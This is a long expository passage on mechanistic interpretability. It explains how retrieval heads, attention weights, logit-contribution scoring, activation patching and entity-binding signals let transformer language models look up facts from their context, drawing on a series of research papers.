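Turning off retrieval heads also hurts performance on more ordinary questions. On questions about recent news articles, Mistral 7B's F1 score, which measures how well the words of its answer match those of the correct one, was 32.3 with 100 retrieval heads off and about 55 with 100 random heads off. On arithmetic word problems that the model solved step by step, turning off the 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 45 percent to 2 percent. Turning off 100 random heads cut it to about 21 percent, so part of the loss comes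 from removing a tenth of the model's heads, whichever they are.

Mistral's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed without the heads that copy best when the model answered without intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's stored knowledge. But MMLU is multiple choice, so the model still has to pick a letter from the context. Mistral can evidently do that without these heads, which suggests that heads like the "correct answer" heads in Haiku are a partly different set.

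### How retrieval fails

Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of error. In one, incomplete retrieval, the model reproduces only part of the needle. For example, it mentions Dolores Park on a sunny day but omits the sandwich. This error began to appear when they ablated the heads with scores above 0.4, leaving only weaker heads, many of which copy only certain phrases.

With more retrieval heads turned off, the model began to invent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. When it did, the remaining retrieval heads put most of their weight on the attention sink at the first tokens of the text. The invented answers were fluent, like the generic aunts' names that Haiku produced when its lookup failed.

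The third error, wrong extraction, also occurred in models with all their heads intact. The retrieval heads were active but read an irrelevant part of the document, and the model copied from there. This is competition between tokens in its simplest form, because only the choice of where to read was wrong.

### What the score leaves out

A head's retrieval score depends on whether its largest weight falls on the token that the model outputs, not on how large that weight is. A head that spreads its weight thinly over a long document can therefore still score 1.

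The score also doesn't measure what the head passes on. A head counts as copying "piano" even if its value-output part adds nothing that favours "piano" and another head supplied the word. And because the output has to match, a head that reads "piano" while the model answers "sofa" doesn't count as copying. The score is therefore of little use for finding cases where the heads read the right token but the model still gave a wrong answer.

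Heads that attend to the right sentence but not to the exact word also score low, although they may help when the model answers in its own words. High-scoring heads evidently do more than the score measures. When Wu and colleagues switched off 100 of them and asked the model to paraphrase a sentence about a clear lake among silver-barked trees, it wrote about a silver cascade on a plateau. With 100 random heads switched off instead, it kept the lake and the trees. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads by their contribution to the output. Removing 20 heads chosen this way did about as much damage as removing 100 chosen by the copying score.

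### Scoring heads by the question

In June 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, proposed a score that does not depend on the answer at all. The question comes after the document, so a head can already attend to the relevant passage while the model processes the question. The new score measures how much of its weight the head spends there:

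$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\; \sum_{j \in D^*} a^{h}_{ij}$$

The question $q$ has $|q|$ tokens, $D^*$ contains the tokens of the relevant passages, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from question token $i$ to document token $j$. If a question has four tokens, and a head's attention weights from them to the relevant passage add up to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 respectively, the score is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. Unlike the copying score, this one depends on the size of the weights, and it counts attention to every token in the passage equally.

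The researchers need to know which passage is relevant, but they don't need the correct answer. They used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember earlier conversations, and averaged each head's score over them. The heads with the highest average scores are the query-focused retrieval heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by copying score. Switching off the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while switching off the top 32 copying heads did much less damage. The query-focused heads were therefore more important for copying, even though they were chosen without a copying test. The difference was smaller in Qwen2.5 7B, where it was clear with 16 heads switched off but narrowed with 32.

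Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the heads they studied work so well. One possibility, which they did not test, is that these heads write information about the relevant passage into the stream at the question, and later heads use it in their queries to find the exact token. If so, removing the earlier heads would deprive the later ones of that information.

The heads can also be used to find relevant passages. The model reads the whole document and the question once, and the researchers add up the attention weight that 16 of its query-focused heads (32 in the largest model) give to each passage. They repeat this with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract the result, which removes the weight a passage attracts regardless of the question. The model then answers from only the five or ten highest-scoring passages.

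Llama 3.1 8B did more than 10 percent better this way than with the full text, both on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, where the model checks claims about whole books. The heads were chosen using LongMemEval questions that need only one piece of evidence, but they also worked on questions that need several and on CLIPPER.

Results for other model sizes show that finding the passage is only part of the task. On CLIPPER, the heads of Llama 3.2 3B ranked 94.6 percent of the relevant chapters in their top five, close to the 98.2 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. With those chapters, the large model's accuracy at judging claims rose from 63.9 to 74.1 percent. The small model's accuracy went from 25.2 to 24.4 percent, even though it had nearly all the evidence in a much shorter text.

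Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to re-rank search results. For each query, they used attention to reorder 200 passages found by a keyword search. On BEIR, a collection of search tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.7 on a measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. The same method with all of the model's heads averaged 48.5, and asking the model to write out a ranking, a few passages at a time, averaged 46.3. With Llama 3.1 70B, the written rankings scored slightly higher than the heads, 51.9 against 50.1, but required more than 200 calls to the model.

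The improvement over copying heads comes from both the new score and the use of realistic questions to choose heads. On LongMemEval, copying heads found 81.5 percent of the relevant passages. When the researchers chose heads with the new score, those chosen on the old needle test found 83.4 percent and those chosen on realistic questions found 85.6 percent. Realistic documents contain passages that nearly match the answer, which needle tests lack, so they better identify heads that can tell the right passage from similar ones.

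### A circuit for answering from a document

Attention scores can suggest which heads matter, but patching gives more direct evidence. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used patching to look for a circuit, the set of components that produces a particular behaviour. In extractive question answering, the answer consists of words from the document. To make sure the model was not answering from memory, they changed facts in the documents. One document placed Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, in Africa, so a model that follows the text should answer "Africa".

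For each question, they also ran a corrupted version with unrelated names in the question and the document. They copied one head's output at a time from the corrupted run into the normal one and kept everything downstream as it was in the normal run, which isolated the head's direct effect on the answer. Copying the outputs of about ten heads together pushed the average probability of the answer below 5 percent. When the model answered from memory instead, a comparable effect required more than 30 heads, and feed-forward layers mattered more. The pattern appeared in Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.

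They also tested the circuit on other material, using NQ-Swap, a set of real search questions with altered answers. Removing the circuit's direct connections to the output in Llama 3 8B lowered the model's accuracy from 84 to 12 percent.

The heads in this circuit attend in different ways. A few, such as head 30 in layer 18 of Vicuna, concentrate on the answer. Others attend strongly to the answer but also spread weight over other tokens, and at least one in Vicuna attends to the last token of the text. All of them affect the output directly, so a search only for heads that concentrate on the answer would miss part of the circuit.

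Basu and colleagues used one of the clean heads to show where an answer came from. For each token of the answer, their method finds the passage where this head's attention peaks. It then ranks these passages by the height of the peak. The method needs no extra run of the model. It identified sources better than asking the model to cite them, searching for the most similar sentence, or measuring how sensitive the output was to each part of the text. In one example, "Russia" appeared several times in the document, and the method picked the occurrence that supported the answer.

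The method works less well when there is nothing to copy. On comparison questions that the model had to answer with only "yes" or "no", the F1 score was 0.14. When the model also had to give supporting words from the text, the score rose to 0.48.

A more serious problem appears when the model ignores the document. In another set of texts, the team replaced the answer with a dash, and the model answered from memory. The clean head still attended strongly to the dash, so a reader who relied on this head would wrongly think the answer came from the text. When the team multiplied the highest attention scores by ten in all heads of three layers, the model followed the document in 92 percent of these cases. Because this changed many heads at once, we can't tell whether the clean head had been reading too weakly or other heads had failed to support it.

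### A fixed part or a role?

Several results support the idea that retrieval heads are fixed parts of a model. If so, a researcher could list them once per model and use the list for every question. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions that were trained further, and the scores of corresponding heads correlated at 0.84 to 0.91. Basu and colleagues found nearly the same heads for questions about countries, capitals and languages.

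Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, compared 18 models, including some that process sound and video, and found that they had largely kept their retrieval heads from the text or image models they were built on. They also hid a six-digit number in a video, either spoken aloud or shown on a banner for one second. Between 69 and 83 percent of the top heads were the same for both versions. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, switching off the top 5 percent of heads reduced correct answers about the spoken number from 98.3 percent to zero, while switching off random heads from the same layers reduced them only to 96.9 percent.

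In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested whether the query-focused heads found on one task are also needed for others. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to the financial regulator, and used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the heads, switched off the top ones, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within each model, switching off the top heads for one task broadly reduced accuracy on the others.

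Patching supported this. Restoring the normal outputs of these heads recovered much, and sometimes nearly all, of the log-probability that the correct answer had lost. Restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not help. But all eight tasks involve retrieving facts from the same kind of document, so the result does not show whether the heads would also serve very different tasks.

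When Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden number with a natural image, the ranking of heads changed more than it had between speech and on-screen text. What the model had to find mattered more than whether it was sound or picture. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) also reports differences between text tasks. Heads that helped with question answering had much less in common with those for a summarisation task with citations. The difference was larger for heads that attend to the text of a finding than for heads that attend to the number of the document to cite.

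*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* reports that the set of active heads also changes from one generated token to the next, and that a fixed list of heads cannot effectively replace the ones active at a given step. Wu and colleagues had already seen part of this in their Llama 2 model, where 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads were active only for certain phrases. A head's average score doesn't show this difference, because a head can score 0.2 by copying a fifth of every needle or by copying one needle in five completely and none of the others.

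These findings can be reconciled if a head stays the same but its role in an answer depends on the text. A head that matches many kinds of content will appear on almost every list of retrieval heads, while a head that matches only numbers will appear when the needle contains a number. "Retrieval head" then describes what a head does on a given set of texts, though some heads do it on nearly all texts. To explain a particular wrong answer, a researcher would have to look at the heads that were active at that token, since a list based on averages may omit the head that attended to the wrong place.

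A list of heads found in one model does not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues found correlations below 0.1 between the head scores of different model families. Those correlations alone are weak evidence of a difference, because the heads in a layer have no natural order, and swapping two of them with all their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Anand and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing tasks. They tested whether removing the heads found on a given task does as much damage in one model as in another, after adjusting for the number of heads removed. The damage in one model predicted only 2 to 15 percent of the variation in another. The models were more consistent in which tasks collapsed, sharing 18 to 59 percent of the variation. A developer who knows which extractions are fragile in one model therefore has some idea of which to test in the next, but has to search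 for the heads again.

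## Retrieval that attention weights do not show

Wu and colleagues found their retrieval heads by recording where each head put its largest weight. A model can also look up an answer without any visible peak in its attention. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* (2026) describes a small transformer that does this. It reads a string of memory bits followed by a binary address, and must output the memory bit at that address. For example, if the memory is 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 and the address is 1 0 1 (5 in binary), the answer is 1, the bit in cell 5 counting from zero.

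Flipping the addressed bit changed the model's output about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for any other memory bit, so the model almost always finds the right cell. But when the memory was large, the answer position's attention barely concentrated on that cell for most addresses. From the attention weights alone, a reader would probably conclude that the model was not looking anything up.

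The experiment comes from *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*, a book whose web page presents it as teaching material, not new research. It is a toy case, but an unusually clear one because the right cell is known for every input.

### How a lookup disappears from view

With a small memory, the lookup is easy to see. A companion post, *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* (2026), explains why the lookup takes two layers. Before the first layer, the residual stream at the last position contains only that position's own token, so a query there can't depend on the whole address. The first layer gathers the address bits at that position. A head in the second layer then uses the complete address to put almost all its attention weight on the right cell.

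Above a certain memory size, a two-layer model performs only slightly better than chance, even if it is wider or trained for longer. A three-layer model solves the task, but its attention no longer has a clear peak.

The attention formula allows this for two reasons. A head's output depends on the values as well as the weights, so a cell with little weight can still contribute a lot. Also, one head may copy the bit from its cell to a position between the cell and the final query, and a later head may read it there, so the final query doesn't have to attend to the cell itself.

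The author used patching to trace the route, copying the residual stream from a normal run into a run with the addressed bit flipped, one layer and one position at a time. The places where this restored the original answer formed a path across the layers from the addressed cell towards the answer position. The data contradicted the author's first guess, that one particular layer refines a lookup that earlier layers begin, and the next guess, that the heads divide the addresses among themselves.

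The flip test is limited too, since it establishes only which cell decides the answer. The output has two possible values, so another cell could shift the logits slightly without changing the answer. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* concludes from the test that the model reads only the addressed cell, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

### A large weight on a small value

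What a head adds to the stream from position $j$ is $a_{ij} W_O v_j$, the weight times the value after the output matrix. Suppose a head at the last "at" of the train example puts weight on only three positions:

| Position | Weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Weight × length | Push towards "nine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana" (first token) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "nine" | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| "leaves" | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

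The first token gets three times the weight of "nine" but adds a vector only a quarter as long. An attention map would make the first token look by far the most important.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the product of weight and length in BERT, an earlier Google model that reads text in both directions. The measurements used 992 Wikipedia passages, each with two paragraphs and a separator token after each paragraph. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separators, and that changing these weights did not affect its predictions.

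The separators contributed little because their larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors, so the two factors largely cancelled. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, where −1 would mean that the largest weights always fell on the shortest vectors. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06, so their weights were a better guide to how much they contributed.

If an attention sink has a very short value vector, a head can put its spare weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. BERT uses separators and punctuation as sinks, while current language models mostly use the first tokens of the text. We can't infer from the BERT measurements how completely short values offset large weights in those newer models.

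A sink also makes the other weights look unimportant. If the first token gets a weight of 0.9 and "nine" gets 0.06, "nine" has more than half of the remaining weight and may supply most of the head's output.

BERT adjusts vector lengths for ordinary words too. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but their attention weights showed almost no such pattern. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words in a way that attention maps don't show. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also matched words with their translations more accurately when they took vector lengths into account.

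### Measuring the push towards the answer

A vector's length does not show its direction. In the table, "leaves" adds a vector almost as long as the one "nine" adds, but it does not push the model towards the right answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) measures how strongly a head pushes the model towards the correct token.

Apart from a rescaling, the model computes the logit of a token $y$ as the dot product of the final stream with a vector $u_y$ that belongs to that token. The new method, logit-contribution scoring, takes the dot product of $u_y$ with what the head adds from position $j$:

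$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\,(a_{ij} W_O v_j) = a_{ij}\,(u_y^{\top} W_O v_j)$$

The last column of the table lists this quantity for a $u_y$ of length 1. A position gets a high value only if the head attends to it and also turns its content into output that favours the answer.

This matters when the answer isn't the word the head reads. Suppose a document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and someone asks which character has been to Paris. A head can read "Eiffel Tower" and push the model towards "Yuki", for instance if an earlier head has copied information about Yuki to that position. The copying score from the needle tests misses a head like this, because the token the head reads differs from the token the model outputs. On NoLiMa, a needle test with questions like this one, the highest copying score for any head was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on the ordinary needle test.

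To find retrieval heads, Gema and colleagues compare the needle with the rest of the text:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the needle and $N$ the number in the whole text. In their worked example, with invented numbers, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head's score is the difference, 4.47. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they read, perhaps because the answer is a common word.

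The researchers average this score over all the correct answer tokens, using only texts where the model's answer was mostly right. The method therefore requires a known answer and a known needle. It finds the heads behind successful retrieval but doesn't by itself explain a failure.

### Disabling the heads it finds

The team disabled the highest-scoring heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families by replacing each head's query with its average over other texts. Each head still passed on values but could no longer adapt its query to the question. They tested the models on 800 new NoLiMa questions with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and scored the overlap between each answer and the correct one from 0 to 1.

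Qwen3-8B normally scored 0.401, but it scored 0.321 with 5 heads disabled and zero with 50. Five of the six models fell to nearly zero with 50 heads disabled, and the sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell to 0.077. When the researchers instead disabled the 50 heads with the highest copying scores on the ordinary needle test, Qwen3-8B still scored 0.292. Disabling random heads made little difference.

The same 50 heads mattered on tests that the researchers had not used to choose them. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, it fell from 0.62 to 0.20. In one BABILong story, Daniel picks up a football in the bedroom and goes to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the football is.

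The new heads' advantage over copying heads was less consistent here. Disabling the new heads caused the largest drop in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and test. On MuSiQue, disabling the copying heads caused a larger drop in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

Disabling heads could have damaged the models in general, so the researchers also tested tasks that don't require finding a fact in a long text. The models had to name the country a city belongs to, answer 100 popular factual questions, and do sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed close to normal. The numbers in a sum are part of the prompt, so the models could still read some information from their context without these heads.

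Another worry is that the method is circular, because it selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing any such head should lower that logit. To test this, the team disabled the heads with the most negative scores. These heads also strongly affect the answer's logit, but their contribution to it comes mainly from outside the needle. Disabling them barely changed performance.

One control kept the comparison between needle and surrounding text but used attention weights alone, without the values. It did worse than the full method on two models. With 50 heads disabled, it left Qwen3-8B at 0.148 instead of zero, and Qwen3-32B at 0.346 instead of 0.077. It did about as well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo, and better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full method. Much of the improvement over the copying score must therefore come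 from a better use of attention weights. Including the values mainly makes the method more reliable across models.

The projection onto $u_y$ treats a head's output as if it went straight to the final logits, but later layers can change it first. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes cases in which later components erase what earlier ones have written, so the projection counts a contribution that never reaches the output. The projection can also miss a head's contribution if a later feed-forward layer turns the head's output into the answer.

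Gema and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with one obtained by patching single heads. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore describe their heads as a group that the model needs for retrieval, and don't claim that each one is necessary.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued in 2019 about what attention weights show. Many of the language models they argued about were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state at each word. A single attention layer then combined the states into a prediction. Papers often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for that prediction.

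Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found that neither held consistently. For film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and how sensitive the prediction was to that word averaged 0.37. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1.

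In one negative review containing "what a waste of time", the network put much of its weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed different weights that put more weight on "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason would be misleading, since "was" would have explained the prediction just as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set these weights separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. Film reviews in the data averaged 179 tokens, and the network reduced each review to one number, so one would expect many sets of weights to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

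They also questioned some of the test cases. On news articles, a network with equal weights for all words scored 0.960, and one with learned weights scored 0.964. Learning the attention weights barely improved the score, so those weights could explain little about the network's predictions.

For a more direct test, they transferred the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 with equal ones. They also trained a recurrent network to match the original network's predictions while attending to different words. With that recurrent network's weights, the simpler network scored only 0.700. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. But on a medical task about types of anaemia, the recurrent network's weights worked as well as the original ones.

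Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a word and the state stored at its position. In a recurrent network, the state at "was" can also contain information about the nearby word "waste". When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on. In the Zambia text, "a" received so much attention because an earlier head had copied information to its position.

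The dispute was also about what counts as an explanation. Someone who asks why a transformer returned a wrong token can test whether the attention weights predict how the output changes when the text changes, without settling that question.

### Tracing the easiest route

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, ran this test on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with up to 4 billion parameters. Their method treats the model as an electrical network. Each token has a node at every layer, and information reaches the answer through connections between nodes. The conductance of the connection from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

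$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{\ell}_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\right)$$

where $\bar{A}^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the attention weight averaged over all heads in the layer. The term $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise, and represents the residual stream. The resistance of a connection is $1/c_\ell(i,j)$, and resistances add up along a route. RIFT finds the route with the lowest total resistance from each token to the answer position, and uses the inverse of that total as the token's score.

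If the answer position gives a token an average weight of 0.1, the connection between them has a resistance of 20. At a weight of 0.01, the resistance is 200. Staying at the same position adds a resistance of only 1 to 2 per layer, so a single weak connection can give a whole route a high resistance.

The researchers replaced individual tokens with random ones of a similar kind and measured how much the answer's logit or log-probability changed. Across 576 prompts, the rank correlation between RIFT's scores and these changes averaged 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the model and task. The correlation between the effects of two different replacements of the same token was only 0.59 to 0.71, so part of the mismatch between RIFT's scores and the measured changes comes from the measurement.

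Attention weights can thus predict influence fairly well. Even the largest single weight from the answer position to a token, averaged over heads, came within 0.2 of RIFT's correlation in every dataset. Including the lengths of the values did not clearly improve the results and made them slightly worse on natural text. The difference from the findings on BERT may come from which words were tested. The tests scored only 12 words per prompt, chosen from the relevant facts and from other text, so they probably left out the sinks at the start of the prompt, where weights mislead most.

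Other ways of combining the same weights did much worse. Attention rollout, an established method, adds up all routes from a token to the answer. In a model with 28 layers, a token has 28 possible routes to the next position but about $3 \times 10^{27}$ to a position 100 tokens later. Early tokens get high scores because they have more routes, so the resulting attention map mainly shows each token's position. A related method, attention flow, also mainly shows position. It ranked the tokens in the order they appeared in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, whatever the text was about.

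RIFT also suggests where the model reads the answer. In at least 94 percent of prompts, the best route from the token with the answer stayed at that token's position for several layers and then jumped directly to the answer position. In the artificial lookup tasks, the jump usually happened at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller Qwen3 models and at layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. The jumps were less regular in the Llama model, where about half happened at layer 16 of 28.

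Jin and colleagues say that they have not causally verified the reading layer. Correctly predicting which token matters doesn't confirm that this layer reads it, because another layer could bring the same value to the answer position. The prompts were also short, at most 307 tokens. Nearly all the answers were correct, so we still don't know how well the method works when a model returns a wrong token.

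### When a map needs an intervention

An attention map records exactly how a head distributed its weight. It can show that one head gave more weight to "six" than to "nine", or that a head spread its weight more widely as the text grew. It can also suggest that a word contributed little directly. In BERT, the lengths of the transformed values typically varied by about a fifth around their average, so an ordinary word with a weight of 0.001 probably had little effect through that head. The word's information may still have arrived through another position, as in the model with the memory bits.

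Attention maps averaged across heads support even fewer conclusions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures when the model was most inclined to use it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These similar averages don't rule out attention as the cause of the failures, because if 10 heads out of 1,000 each gave the word 0.1 less weight, the average would fall by only 0.001.

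To find out whether an answer depends on a token, a researcher has to change the token and see whether the answer changes. A direct test of RIFT's proposed reading layer, layer 20, would block the answer position from reading the relevant token in that layer and compare the damage to the answer with the damage from doing the same in other layers.

The same caution applies to wrong answers, because a head may visibly favour "six" but have an output too weak to affect the result. To learn whether that preference caused the error, researchers have to replace the head's attention weights with those from a successful run.

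## Looking up which person goes with which object

To answer "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", a model must link each person to the right item, which researchers call binding. A head that matches only on being something that somebody loves cannot single out "tea", because all four items have that property. Lists of pairs suit patching because a researcher can reshuffle the pairs and know which answer each arrangement should produce.

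Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models represent binding with vectors called binding IDs. In the example, "Tim" and "tea" would carry matching IDs, different from those at "Ann" and "ale". Later work suggested that these IDs mostly encode order, so that a model finds "tea" by looking up the fourth group in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and showed that this explanation works for short lists but fails for long ones.

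### Three signals

In their account, the answer position collects three signals before any head fetches the answer.

The positional signal encodes where the queried pair stands in the list. Tim is in the fourth group, so the model fetches the item from the fourth group. The lexical signal encodes the queried word, "Tim", and the model fetches the item that goes with that word. This works because an earlier head can copy information about "Tim" forward to "tea", and a later head's key at "tea" can then include that information.

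The lexical signal fails if the question is "Who loves tea?" because the position of "Tim" would have to contain information about "tea". The causal mask prevents this, since "tea" comes later in the text. Instead, heads copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" in the list. When "tea" appears again in the question, a head there copies the pointer from the earlier "tea". The answer position then receives the pointer and uses it to find "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the reflexive signal, because the pointer starts at the answer token and leads back to it.

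They tested the detour in Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention from the queried word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy on questions about the first member of a group to 6 percent. When the answer came later in the group, accuracy was still 90 percent even when they blocked attention from the queried word to every listed item in all layers. In these cases, the queried word supplies the lexical signal without needing information from the list.

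### Making the signals disagree

In an ordinary text all three signals lead to "tea", so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore patched in a state from a donor text:

"Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the residual stream at the answer position from this run into the run that asks about Tim. They did this at the last layer before the model fetches the answer. From there on, the model reads the original list with the donor's signals, and each signal leads to a different item:

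| Signal | What it encodes in the donor text | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

"Pie" is an ambiguous result because it is also the correct answer to the donor text, so the copied state might have contained the finished answer rather than a pointer. The team tested this with donor texts whose answer did not occur in the original list, such as one in which Ann loved cod. The model did not answer "cod" after a patch at the same layer, but it did after a patch one layer later. The earlier state must therefore have contained a pointer that matched nothing in the original list, while the later state must have contained the word itself.

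### Lists of twenty groups

When the list had 20 groups, the positional signal determined the answer almost by itself if it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it determined only about 20 percent of the answers if it pointed to the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals determined many of the other answers, and most of the rest came from groups close to the one the positional signal pointed to. For instance, if the copied position was group 10, an answer from group 9 or 11 was more likely than one from group 3.

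The middle groups are also hard to tell apart in the model's internal states. Linear probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the states at their tokens, but the states for middle groups overlapped, and more so as the list grew.

Whether the lexical or the reflexive signal takes over depends on the order of words within a group. One task used groups of three, such as "John performed rock music on the piano". Questions about the person, who comes first, relied on the reflexive signal. Questions about the instrument, which comes last, relied mainly on the lexical signal, and questions about the genre used both. One would expect this pattern from left-to-right attention.

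All nine models behaved similarly on two tasks, and two of them did so on eight more. The positional signal was stronger in larger Qwen models.

The donor texts force the signals to conflict, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary lists. When the team made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the item both pointed to. When a lexical or reflexive signal pointed to a word missing from the list, the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered over neighbouring groups. If those two signals fail in an ordinary text, the likely error is therefore an item from a neighbouring group, but the study does not measure how often they fail.

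### One formula for all three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals into a small model of the patched runs. It gives each group $i$ in a list of $n$ groups a logit:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to are $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve centred on $i_P$, so groups near $i_P$ also gain something. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for the group named in the braces and 0 for all others, so the lexical and reflexive signals each raise a single group. Their weights may differ from one place in the list to another. The width of the bell also depends on the place:

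$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

After fitting, the bell was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

An example with invented numbers shows why a wide bell is harmless as long as another signal helps. Suppose the question is about group 10, and the bell adds 2.0 to group 10 and 1.8 to each of its neighbours. If the lexical signal adds another 4 to group 10, its lead over each neighbour is 4.2, and the softmax makes it about 67 times as probable as group 9. Without the lexical signal, the lead is 0.2, and group 10 is only 1.2 times as probable as group 9.

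To fit the formula, the team ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ and averaged the resulting probabilities. They then compared the formula's predictions with averages they had held back, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. For Gemma 2 2B on the music task, the results were:

| Version of the formula | Person | Genre | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
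| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single spike | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's main comparison pits the full formula, which averages 0.95, against position alone, which averages 0.44, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess. The 0.44 is for the spike version of position alone, which puts all the probability on one group and so scores badly whenever the model gives a neighbour more probability. The bell version scores much higher, though still clearly below the full formula. The formula is fitted to averages over many runs, so a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95 percent of individual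 answers.

### Is this why models forget the middle?

Language models often recall facts from the beginning and end of a long text better than facts from the middle, a pattern Liu and colleagues described in 2024 as information getting "lost in the middle". The cause could be a positional signal that is sharp at both ends of a list and blurred in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this idea by inserting sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups, which made the lists longer without adding pairs.

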